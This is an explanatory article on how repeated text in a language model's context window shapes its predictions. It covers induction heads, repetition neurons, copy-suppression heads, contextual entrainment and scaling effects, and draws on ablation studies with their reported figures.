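# What repetition in the context window does to a language model's outputs and priorities

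## How a transformer reads repeated text

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. That text fills the model's context window and can include instructions, documents, earlier turns of a conversation and the model's own output. The same words often appear there more than once, as when a user pastes a request twice, a search tool returns five articles copied from one press release, or a log repeats the same error message forty times. This repetition can make the model more likely to copy text, trap it in a loop, improve its answer to a question, make a claim look better supported than it is, or make the model more likely to follow an instruction. These effects have different causes, and some reverse as the number of copies grows.

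Almost all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017, and most effects of repetition on them come from how transformers process text.

### From tokens to probabilities

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the probability of a text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. The model therefore only has to predict one token at a time. To write a paragraph, it predicts a token, appends it to the context and then predicts the next one.

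Each token enters as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it: the output of an attention block, then the output of a feed-forward block. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the total into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

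$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a token has a probability of 3%, and something in the context adds 2 to its logit and leaves every other logit unchanged. This multiplies the token's odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.031 to 0.229, which is a probability of about 19%. The same addition would raise a token at 50% to 88%, but a token at 0.001% only to 0.007%. A reader of the output would probably notice the change at 3% but not the one at 0.001%, although the logit increases by the same amount in both cases.

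Every block adds to the residual stream, so a token's logit is a sum of contributions from separate parts of the network (setting aside some normalisation steps). Researchers can therefore trace the rise in a repeated word's logit to particular components and switch those components off.

### Attention and the causal mask

The feed-forward blocks process each position separately. Attention is the only operation that makes one token's representation depend on another's, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) points out, so an earlier copy can affect a later prediction only through attention.

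An attention block consists of many attention heads running in parallel. At each position, every head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream. The head scores the current position's query against the keys of that position and all earlier ones, while a causal mask blocks later positions. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head adds the weighted average of the values to the residual stream at the current position. Only the last position therefore has access to the entire context, and the logits there determine the next token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) bases its search for hidden triggers on this fact.

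Because of the causal mask, a model given a prompt that lists four answer options before the question has to process the options without the question. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) address this limit in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* by repeating the whole prompt, so that the model can use the question in the first copy when it processes the options in the second.

Repeating one token can also increase its total share of a head's attention. If a head gives a token 10% of its weight, adding a second copy with exactly the same score raises the combined share to 2/11, or 18%. Four copies get 31%. In general, $n$ equal copies act like a single copy whose score has risen by $\ln n$, so each extra copy adds less than the one before. If everything in the context is doubled instead, the token's two copies together still get 10%. Repeating one sentence therefore affects attention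 differently from repeating the whole prompt, regardless of what the sentence says. Real heads depart from this calculation because two copies of a word rarely get the same score, since they sit at different positions and follow different text.

### The KV cache

Generation has two phases. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. In the decoding phase, it processes one new token at a time, using the keys and values of all the tokens before it. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that only the current token's query enters this calculation. Implementations therefore store past keys and values in a KV cache and discard past queries. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the number of model parameters stays the same.

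The standard scheme does not merge duplicates, so a 500-token instruction given twice takes up 1,000 rows of the cache in every layer. The second copy's rows differ from the first's because the residual stream now carries information about the preceding text, including the first copy. Later text can outweigh the first copy's rows, but it does not change them.

### Weights and context

Training sets the weights, meaning the matrices that turn tokens into vectors, vectors into queries, keys and values, and the final vector into logits. Ordinary use of the model does not change them. The context is different in every session, and the model computes the context's effects anew from the current text.

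The effect of text in the context window is easy to confuse with persistence, an effect that remains in a new session without the text that caused it. This is because a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. The word "learning" suggests a lasting change, but Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, describe it as a use of the prompt "without any parameter updates". A sentence repeated a hundred times in one conversation can affect every later prediction in it without changing the model's weights. Persistence would require something else, such as further training on the transcript.

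### Base models, chat models and message roles

Developers usually train a base model to predict the next token on a huge body of raw text, then train it further on conversations and instructions to produce an instruction-tuned model. Hugging Face, which distributes open models, illustrates the difference with SmolLM2-135M, a base model, and SmolLM2-135M-Instruct, its instruction-tuned version. The distinction matters here because many experiments on copying use base models, while most people talk to tuned ones.

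A chat with a tuned model looks like an exchange of separate messages, each with a role. The system message usually comes first and contains instructions for the model's behavior. User messages contain the user's input, assistant messages the model's replies, and tool messages the output of programs such as a search engine or code interpreter. Some model developers add a developer role for the company that builds the application. According to DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec*, a mirror of a 2024 OpenAI document, the application assigns these roles and the model does not generate them.

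The model receives a chat as one sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows how software joins the messages together, with control tokens to mark where each begins and who is speaking. The markers differ even between models built on the same base, and a model performs drastically worse with the wrong ones. According to Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, language models "do not intrinsically have special handling for roles". A sentence in a system message and the same sentence in a web page that a tool fetched both become rows in the same cache. Any difference in their authority has to come from training on the markers, and developers do train models to follow an instruction hierarchy. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, *OpenAI harmony 响应格式*, a Chinese version of the format guide, gives the order as system, developer, user, assistant, tool.

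### Kinds of repetition

The repeated text that influences a prediction can come from the prompt, the model's own output, or the training data. Repetition in the prompt is the easiest to study because an experimenter can add or remove a copy and hold the rest constant. Repetition in the output reinforces itself because each token the model writes becomes context for the next one. Repetition in the output isn't always a fault. Leviathan and colleagues observe that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often learn to restate parts of the user's request.

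Repetition in the training data affects a model through its weights, before the conversation starts. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, cites earlier research on models that express high confidence in wrong information that appeared often in their training data. This effect can confound tests of other kinds of repetition. If a model rates a claim repeated in the prompt as true, the cause may be those copies or frequent exposure to the claim in training. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, reduced this risk by using 100 statements that are not available online, though they acknowledge that the training data may still have included similar claims.

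Repetition also varies in form. An exact copy shares every token with the original. A paraphrase shares the meaning but perhaps few of the tokens. Repeated structure keeps the pattern and changes the content, as in "Paris is part of France. Rome is part of Italy." Different mechanisms in the model match different things. Induction heads, for instance, look up an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely, so a paraphrase with new wording gives them little to match.

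Other effects need much less overlap. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the unfinished sentence "Greece is located on the continent of". Without any context, the model confidently completed it correctly. Putting "Japan is in Asia" in front raised the probability of "Asia", as did a differently worded sentence about the size of Asia, or just the word "Asia". The researchers found that words that had already appeared became more probable even when they were picked at random, and they call this effect contextual entrainment.

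### Four outcomes

Studies of repetition measure the probability of a token or sentence, accuracy on a task, the judged truth of a claim, or compliance with an instruction. People often cite a result for one of these as if it applied to another.

Probability is the most direct measure, since researchers can read it off the model without waiting for an answer. Niu and colleagues report that distracting tokens typically start at probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, and that an appearance in the context can multiply these by 10 to 100. Even the largest of those increases, applied to the likeliest of those tokens, reaches only 10%. For whole sentences, Liu and Chu take the average log-probability per token with the sentence $c$ placed before a query $q$, and subtract the average without it:

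$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i=1}^{|c|}\left[\log \pi(c_i \mid c, q, c_{<i}) - \log \pi(c_i \mid q, c_{<i})\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns, and $c_{<i}$ denotes the sentence's tokens before the $i$-th. A value of 2.1 means that the sentence's tokens have become about eight times as probable on average (geometric mean).

Task accuracy, the share of questions that the model answers correctly, can stay flat even when probabilities change considerably. Suppose the token that rose from 3% to 19% is a wrong answer, and the right answer started at 70%. The right answer falls to 59% but is still the most likely answer. A model that always picks the most likely token gives the same reply as before, while one that samples at random errs more often.

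Liu and Chu's measurements show this gap. They placed a true but unhelpful statement, such as "Paris is part of France", before questions such as which country Tokyo is in. The probability of repeating the statement rose by 2.11 in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 2.14 in the instruction-tuned version, on the scale above. Despite these similar increases, accuracy fell much more in the base model, from 80.1% to 60.5%, than in the tuned one, from 82.8% to 77.7%.

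Researchers measure judged truth by asking the model to rate claims. Bouleimen and colleagues had models act as social media users scrolling through five short feeds, with the same claim in each, and then rate that claim and three new ones from 1 to 7. Two of the four models rated the repeated claim about a point higher for truth, one rated it barely higher, and one showed no significant difference. A rating is a token the model generates, so it may rise because the model treats the claim as better supported or because familiar text gets higher ratings on any scale. For this reason, the researchers also collected ratings of importance, interest and sentiment.

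A program can often check compliance, meaning whether a response does what an instruction asked. Lavrenko (2026), in *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, gave seven instruction-tuned models 300 medical multiple-choice questions, with an instruction to work through eight headed steps and hold back the answer until the third. The instruction appeared in the system message, before the question, after it, or in several of these places. With two copies instead of one, the share of responses that passed all eight checks rose from 90.22% to 93.17%. The share of correct answers was 60.21% in both cases, although results differed for some pairings of a model with a question. Of the 2,100 pairings, 170 produced more correct answers with two copies and 171 produced more with one.

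## Attention heads that copy earlier text

A language model is more likely to write a sequence of words after reading it once in its context window. Much of this copying comes from induction heads, which researchers understand better than almost any other part of the model.

### A circuit of two heads

Suppose each word is one token and the context reads "Velda Korrin opened the gate. Then Velda". Velda Korrin is a made-up name, so the model did not learn from its training data that "Korrin" follows "Velda". Two attention heads in different layers can still predict "Korrin" as the next word.

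The head in the earlier layer attends, at every position, to the previous token. At "Korrin", it copies information about "Velda" into the residual stream, which marks "Korrin" as a token that came after "Velda". It marks "opened" as coming after "Korrin" in the same way. The head in the later layer computes its keys from these marks. At the second "Velda", its query matches the mark on "Korrin", so it attends to "Korrin" and raises that word's logit. If the model then writes "Korrin", the query at this new token matches the mark on "opened", and the circuit raises the logit of "opened". After one match, the model can copy a whole passage by repeating this step.

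Researchers call the earlier head a previous-token head and the later one an induction head. Together they implement the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B] for any tokens A and B. The circuit normally needs two layers, because an earlier layer must add information about the preceding token to "Korrin" before the induction head can use it.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) first described the circuit in transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads copied earlier tokens crudely, raising the probability of an earlier word wherever training statistics made it a plausible successor to the current one. In a two-layer model, some heads, called induction heads, took account of what had followed the current token earlier in the text. They still attended to the right places when the researchers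 fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary language statistics are useless. When the current token had not occurred before, they attended to the first token of the text and did nothing.

Different circuits can make an attention head copy earlier text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, one head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes its position to a later head, the induction head, which attends to the token after that copy. Tracing a head's circuit through the weights is much harder in large models with feed-forward blocks, so the paper defines induction heads by what they do on repeated random tokens.

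### Two scores

The definition requires both prefix matching and copying. A head shows prefix matching if it attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and copying if its output raises the logit of whatever token it attends to.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, describe a standard way to measure prefix matching. They drew 50 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common 4% of the vocabulary, and repeated the sequence four times. A head's score is its average attention from each token to the tokens that directly followed it in earlier repeats, averaged over five random sequences. In Llama-3-8B, some heads scored as high as 0.98, so almost all their attention went to those tokens, but only about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or more.

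A head's prefix-matching and copying scores can differ, because separate matrices determine where it reads and what it writes. Olsson and colleagues give three examples from a model with 13 billion parameters. A head that copied text literally scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. A second scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. Given a sentence in English, French and German, it attended to the word in the earlier version that corresponded to the next word of the translation, and the researchers guess that later layers turn its output into a word in the right language. A third head scored 0.94 and 0.69. On lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the digit depends on the categories of the two words, it put about 65% of its attention from the colon on earlier lines of the correct type. Heads that copy random tokens can thus also match by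 meaning or category, so some of them may match a paraphrase to the original even where the wording differs.

Olsson and colleagues also argued that induction heads drive much of in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In the 34 transformers they studied, this ability jumped early in training, just as induction heads formed, except in one-layer models, which never showed the jump. When the researchers changed the architecture so that each token's key could include part of the previous token's key, one-layer models showed the jump too. This fits the theory, because the change replaces the function of the previous-token head.

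They then switched heads off, a method called ablation. In small models without feed-forward blocks, switching off the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning by this measure. They had no ablations for their largest models, so the evidence there was mainly correlational.

In a replication published alongside the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, tested how much the simple rule leaves out by replacing the attention scores of heads in two-layer models with idealized ones. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, attention to exact [A][B] … [A] matches, or to the first token, recovered about 65%. Matching on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The rest presumably comes from looser matches.

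### Ablations in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova ran the missing test on Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the prompt labeled repeating sequences such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and random ones such as "Z E W F" as "Bar", and the model had to label a new sequence. Because the labels are meaningless, the model has to rely on the examples. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The researchers ranked all heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the output of the top 1% or 3% with its average over other text. For comparison, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers. With ten examples in the prompt, accuracy on this task was:

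| Condition | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| All heads intact | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 1% of induction heads ablated | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Top 3% of induction heads ablated | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Random 3% of heads ablated | 79.7% | 84.1% |
| Top 3% kept, induction attention blocked | 58.7% | 61.2% |

Removing about ten induction heads, out of 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, eliminated most of the benefit of the examples. Removing random heads also did some damage, so the fairest estimate of the induction heads' contribution is the gap between the targeted and random ablations. With 3% of heads removed, that gap is 28 points in Llama and 12 in InternLM.

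The last row of the table shows the effect of changing only the heads' attention pattern. The researchers kept the heads but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed earlier labels, line breaks and colons. In InternLM, this hurt performance more than removing the heads. A likely reason is that attention weights must sum to one, so a blocked head still attends to other tokens and adds irrelevant information to the residual stream.

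Exact copying alone would not explain all the results. In another task, "Foo" marked pairs of a fruit and an animal, such as "grape shark", and "Bar" marked pairs of a piece of furniture and a profession. The researchers filtered out examples that closely resembled the query, but ablating 3% of induction heads still cut Llama's accuracy from 99.4% to 69.4%. With random heads ablated instead, accuracy was 98.3%. On ordinary language tasks the effect varied. When Llama sorted sentences into subjective and objective, ablating 1% of induction heads removed 63.8% of the benefit of having ten examples rather than none, while ablating random heads removed 11.8%. For detecting hate speech, ablating induction heads did no more harm than ablating random ones.

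These ablations show that the intact model depends on the heads for the task, but they cannot rule out other contributors, as Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge. The researchers also picked the heads by a behavioral score without tracing the circuit behind each one. Copying has other sources too. For example, Niu and colleagues attribute contextual entrainment to a set of heads they identified by a different method.

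### Repetition neurons

Feed-forward blocks also play a part. Each contains thousands of neurons, units whose activity depends on the vector at the current position. Some, which researchers call repetition neurons, become much more active when a model starts to repeat itself. Only attention can compare two positions, but these neurons can respond to the information it brings in.

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, looked for them in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 458,752 neurons. They collected 1,000 texts in which the model had slipped into repetition, and marked where each repetition began. For every neuron they then calculated

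$$\Delta_n = \bar a_n^{\text{after}} - \bar a_n^{\text{before}},$$

the neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens from that point on, minus its average over the 30 tokens before. The neurons with the largest differences count as repetition neurons. Most of them sit in the last layers.

The researchers set groups of 250 such neurons to zero and tested the model on the Foo-and-Bar tasks. They report recall, the share of sequences of one class that the model labels correctly. With ten examples in the prompt, zeroing neurons in the last fifth of the layers lowered recall on patterned sequences by 38 to 68 percentage points, depending on the task. Zeroing neurons in the middle fifth lowered it by at most 7 points. Removing the top 3% of induction heads lowered it by 53 to 77 points. When the researchers removed these heads and the late neurons together, recall fell by more than 90 points on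 three of the five tasks.

Recall on patterned sequences somewhat overstates the damage from removing the induction heads. Without them, the model answered "Bar", the label for random sequences, more often, so it labeled more of the random sequences correctly. On the "X H X H" task, recall fell by 77 points for patterned sequences and rose by 14.5 for random ones. The two classes were equally common, so overall accuracy fell by about 31 points.

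Doan and colleagues conclude that induction heads detect a repeated pattern and then activate the repetition neurons, which enforce repeated output. The joint ablation only partly fits this account. If the heads acted only through those neurons, and nothing else activated the neurons, removing either group would do as much damage as removing both. Removing both did more damage, which suggests that the heads also influence the output by other routes, or that the neurons receive input from heads that the researchers did not remove.

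The researchers also tried to reduce repetition in the model's own writing, using 100 texts and intervening where the repetition began. Silencing the late neurons reduced repetition by up to 40%. Ablating the top 3% of induction heads also reduced it sharply, though ablating more of them brought some repetition back. Both interventions ruin the model's ability to use examples. Silencing the middle neurons also reduced repetition and did much less harm. When the model translated Czech, German and Chinese into English without examples, silencing the middle neurons changed BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, by less than one point. Silencing the late neurons lowered it by 12.0, 6.7 and 5.8 points respectively.

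Excessive influence from induction heads is one proposed cause of repetition loops. Reducing the influence of all these heads is a poor way to prevent loops, because they also help a model follow the examples in its prompt.

### Heads that suppress copying

Some heads suppress copying. Olsson and colleagues noticed that models with more than 16 layers contain a few heads that attend to the same tokens an induction head would, but lower those tokens' logits. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains one such head in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters).

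Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of the model predict "love", apparently because it has just appeared. A head in layer 10 then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". An induction head's query matches the current token, here "and", while this suppression head's query matches the token that the model is about to predict. The suppression head therefore acts only when other components have already made a copy likely and the word is present in the context.

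The evidence for this comes partly from the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token puts it among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text. The head also opposes induction on repeated random tokens more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 Small. The researchers found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker ones in the Pythia family of open research models, but worked out the mechanism in detail only for GPT-2 Small.

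Lowering the probability of a word that is already in the context can improve predictions because naive copying is often wrong. For example, in a sentence about Adobe users who chose easy-to-guess Adobe passwords, the early layers predicted "Adobe" again right after the "Adobe" in "Adobe passwords". Most heads in GPT-2 Small make the model more overconfident, but the suppression head makes it less overconfident. It is an open question whether the head forms in training for that reason.

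The model's output depends on the balance between copying and suppression, because their contributions add up in the logit. Suppose a word starts at a probability of 3% and the copying heads add 3 to its logit. This alone would raise the probability to 38%, but if a suppression head subtracts 1, the word ends at 19%. Two models with equally strong induction heads can therefore respond differently to the same repeated text. Copying heads that added only 2, with no suppression, would also produce 19%, so an experimenter who measures only the output can't distinguish the two cases.

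Suppression also makes ablations harder to interpret, because a small drop in the logit after heads are removed doesn't prove that they contributed little. If an experimenter removes the copying heads in this example, the suppression head no longer has a predicted copy to act on, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3. McDougall and colleagues measured this effect, called self-repair, on sentences like "John and Mary went out, and Mary gave a drink to", which should end in "John". After they removed three heads that copy the name, later heads compensated for part of the drop, and two suppression heads accounted for 39% of that compensation.

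### Patterns with several continuations

The induction rule predicts a single next token only if the same token has always followed the current one. If the context contains "Velda Korrin" and later "Velda Marsh", the head may attend to both surnames at a third "Velda" and raise the logits of both. Matching a longer prefix can help, since the words before "Velda" may differ. But in a run of identical letters, the same letters precede each position, so no prefix of manageable length distinguishes one position from another. This makes it hard for the model to end the run at the right point, though it can easily predict the next letter.

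*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 copy strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. Models that copied random strings almost perfectly sometimes failed badly on long runs of one letter, either writing far too many letters or stopping early. Qwen3.5 also returned nothing in 112 trials, none of them with random strings.

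The researchers proved that one class of transformers cannot solve the problem for long runs, however wide the network. In these models, position affects only the attention scores, through a bias that levels off with distance. Each extra copy of a letter changes attention less than the one before. Because a computer stores numbers with limited precision, the effect of one more letter eventually rounds to zero, and the model produces the same logits after $k$ letters as after $k+1$. If it correctly writes the last letter of the copy, it then has to write another, and it continues until the context window is full.

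The theorem assumes a particular rounding method and doesn't cover rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Llama models use. The researchers trained a six-layer transformer with RoPE for this task alone, and it still had trouble. Near the maximum training length of 2,000, it copied 97% of random strings perfectly but only 26% of single-letter strings, with large differences between training runs.

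Guo and colleagues also constructed a two-layer transformer that copies by position. Heads in the first layer always attend to the marker at the start of the source text or, during copying, to the marker at the start of the copy. Each head uses a rotation of the value vector to record the remainder when the distance from that marker is divided by one small prime. With the primes 5, 7, 11 and 13, a model that has copied 38 letters holds the remainders 3, 3, 5 and 12. The second layer attends to the next source position, which has remainders 4, 4, 6 and 0, and copies letter 39 from there. After the last letter, the same rule retrieves the end marker, so the model stops. By the Chinese remainder theorem, no two distances below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 share all four remainders.

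A trained version of this design perfectly copied every test string up to length 2,000, including strings of one repeated letter. At lengths between 2,008 and 5,000, longer than any string in its training, it averaged 98.0% on random strings and 99.8% on repeated-letter ones. At 5,008, accuracy on random strings fell to 0.35%. A model that relied on the remainders would be expected to fail just past 5,005, so this drop is better evidence of the mechanism than the high scores, which another method might also have produced. The result shows that a small transformer can learn to copy by position, but it is not evidence that commercial chat models do so.

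### When the second mention means something else

Repeating a word can also be correct when the two mentions mean different things. "She will go to France or Spain or Germany or France" sounds redundant by itself, but reasonable after a sentence saying that Mary will study philosophy in France or Spain, or mathematics in Germany or France. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald, 2026) uses such sentences to examine what determines whether a model repeats a word.

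In the first test, people supplied the missing last word of a text. When the context called for repeating an earlier word, 72.3% wrote that word, compared with 28.2% after a plain list that also mentioned it twice. A similar test covered twelve language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Most of those above about 400 million parameters repeated the word in the right context but not after the list. The smallest model copied the most recent country, producing "Germany or Germany".

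The researchers then tested whether a model represents the two mentions of "France" differently. They took the activations at one mention and inserted them at a "France" in another text that could continue with either field of study. Activations from the "France" that went with physics made "physics" more likely, and those from the one that went with math made "math" more likely. The word was the same, so the difference must come from information about the context that the model had attached to it. This evidence is causal because the researchers changed the activations and saw the output change.

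Boguraev and colleagues' evidence about induction heads is weaker. In Llama-2-7B, they examined nine heads that earlier research had identified as important for repeating sentences. At the blank, these heads attended strongly to the second "France" of the opening sentence, but they showed no such attention after the plain list. The researchers infer that the heads select the mention that the context licenses. But an attention map shows only where a head reads, not what it writes, whether later components cancel that output, or whether the answer would change without the head. The suppression head in GPT-2 Small attends strongly to earlier words and makes them less likely, so even strong attention to "France" doesn't prove that a head promotes "France".

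Ordinary prefix matching is a simpler explanation that also fits these maps. The opening sentence contains "Germany or France", and the text to complete ends in "Germany or", so matching those two words is enough to find "France" without tracking which country goes with which subject. The plain list contains no "Germany or" to match. When the researchers reversed the order in the opening sentence to "France or Germany", the heads attended much less to the key word, and the models repeated it less often. The order had no significant effect on people, with 62.1% repeating the word after the matching order and 58.2% after the reversed one.

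The models evidently attach different contexts to the two mentions, but it is unclear whether the induction heads use that information here or mainly follow the wording. An experimenter could test whether the answer depends on the heads' attention from the blank to the second "France" by blocking that attention, as Crosbie and Shutova did for labels. Keeping "Germany or France" in the opening sentence but removing the two fields of study could separate the effect of meaning from that of wording.

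## How one or many exposures change the next prediction

Induction heads copy a word when the token that preceded it comes up again. Contextual entrainment, which Niu and colleagues found even for words picked at random, needs no such match. For a token $w$ in a context $c$ placed before a question $q$, its size is

$$\Delta(w) = \log \pi(w \mid c, q) - \log \pi(w \mid q)$$

The second term subtracts the probability the token had anyway, so a common word does not score higher just for being common.

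Semantic priming, a different effect, raises the probability of words that are related to the context but do not occur in it, as when "doctor" makes "nurse" more likely. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a 2020 experiment on BERT, a model that fills in blanks. Putting a related word before a sentence helped BERT find the missing word when the sentence left many possibilities open, but made the answer less likely when the sentence already pointed to it. Structural priming raises the probability of a sentence that has the same grammatical structure as an earlier one, even if the two have no words in common.

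Any of these effects can cause distraction, which usually means that the context makes the right answer less likely or leads the model to a wrong one. Entrainment often occurs without distraction.

### One mention of a word

Niu and colleagues took facts from a public dataset and placed one of four kinds of context before each question. For a question about the color of mangoes, the context could be related ("On the inside, bananas are white"), irrelevant ("The capital of Canada is Ottawa"), a random word ("Promotion") or false ("On the inside, bananas are green"). In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, the word from the context became more likely in all four conditions, an effect called entrainment. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so meaning affects the size of entrainment but isn't required for it to occur.

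Irrelevant sentences and random words slightly lowered the right answer's logit in every model except the instruction-tuned one, but related sentences could raise it. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of" alone, Llama-3.1-8B favored "love" and "football". When a sentence about the language of Russia came first, it favored "Spanish".

To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers attached a switch to each of the model's 1,024 heads and trained the switches to favor the right answer over the distracting one while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, this selected 36 heads. With all heads on, a distracting sentence raised the logit of the wrong capital from 8.75 to 12.99 and moved it from about 1,757th place among all tokens to 38th. With the 36 heads off, the same sentence raised the logit only from 7.87 to 8.01. The right capital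 kept first place in both cases, so the model showed strong entrainment without giving wrong answers.

The sentence also raised the logit of the right capital, by 1.17 with the heads on and 1.72 with them off. Switching off the heads stopped the copying but kept the benefit of seeing a similar fact, which suggests the two effects depend on different parts of the network.

These "entrainment heads" may do more than copy words, because the training that selected them favored removing any head that helped the wrong answer. In one example, the context said "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" and the question asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" rose to second place, ahead of "Moscow", although it was not in the prompt. This is semantic priming, and switching off the same heads moved "Berlin" down to 53rd place. The number of selected heads also varied by subject, from 30 for the languages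 of countries to 110 for the makers of products.

### One sentence before a question

A single token is a small part of an answer, so Liu and Chu measured entrainment for whole sentences. They tested 26 models from seven families on factual questions and on opinion questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll.

In the factual test, the statement before the question was either a true statement about another subject ("Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo) or a false answer to the question ("Tokyo is part of France"). The models then answered freely. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the correct answer.

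| Model | No statement | True, other subject | False, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0 | 7.6 | 29.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 80.8 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4 | 54.4 | 38.1 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 80.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 |

The fall from 79.4% to 22.4% in the base version of Llama is dramatic, but copying may not explain all of it. Someone who reads "Tokyo is part of France" and then has to say which country Tokyo is in could reasonably take the statement as a premise. A true statement about Paris offers no such excuse, so the fall to 44.7% is better evidence of harmful copying. (The smaller fall to 60.5% reported earlier comes from a test that paired statements and questions differently.)

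Instruction tuning reduced the damage from both kinds of statement in all three families. The probability of repeating the statement rose about as much in the tuned Llama as in the base one, so tuning seems to change mainly what the model does despite entrainment. Base models may also have scored badly because they continue text, and so may follow the statement with another instead of answering the question. This might explain why Gemma's base version did worse after a true statement than after a false one.

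For the opinion questions, Liu and Chu put a statement about one issue, such as immigrant neighbors, before a question about another, such as the importance of family, and checked whether the model took the same side as it had without the statement. Answers that originally leaned towards support stayed on that side in 82.1% of cases after a supportive statement and 73.4% after an opposing one. Answers that originally leaned towards opposition stayed on that side in 63.6% of cases after an opposing statement and 54.9% after a supportive one. The direction of the statement made a difference of about 9 points. Many answers changed sides even when the statement agreed with them, so imitation of the statement's stance cannot be the main cause of the changes. The researchers judged sides by comparing numerical representations of the answers with two reference statements, a method that may have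 misclassified some answers.

Liu and Chu also looked for entrainment heads. They trained switches separately for each of 16 kinds of fact and kept the heads that appeared in at least half of the results, or 2% to 4% of each model's heads. Turning these off reduced entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11 on average, while turning off the same number of random heads left it at 2.01. Some heads therefore contribute to entrainment across kinds of fact, even if each kind also involves heads of its own.

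Across the six models, a true but unhelpful statement lowered average accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%. Turning off the shared heads nearly halved entrainment but raised accuracy only to 64.5%, recovering less than a quarter of the loss. The tuned version of Llama recovered almost completely, from 77.7% to 82.2%, while Gemma's base version rose only from 7.8% to 9.3%. Without any statement, turning off the shared heads lowered average accuracy by 2.3 points.

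### Larger models

In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured token-level entrainment in seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the logit increase caused by a false statement fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the increase caused by a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. The Pythia models showed the same two trends.

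The difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two probabilities, so these numbers are easier to interpret as changes in the probability of the distracting word relative to the right answer. A true, related sentence multiplied this relative probability by about 300 in the smallest model and by less than 2 in the largest. A random word multiplied it by about 2 in the smallest model and about 9 in the largest. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns and at filtering out content that conflicts with what they learned in training. A random word conflicts with nothing, so the filtering would not apply. The researchers did not look inside the models to test this explanation.

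The newer models that Liu and Chu tested partly fit this account. On the opinion questions, entrainment fell from 3.91 in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the 32-billion-parameter one. Even in the larger model, the statement's tokens became about 28 times as probable on average. Sentences that did not appear in the prompt showed the opposite trend. A sentence that matched neither the statement nor the question gained roughly 0.4 to 0.6 in the smallest models of each family and 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest. In larger models, the context thus raised the probability of the exact sentence less, but it had more influence on other sentences of the same kind.

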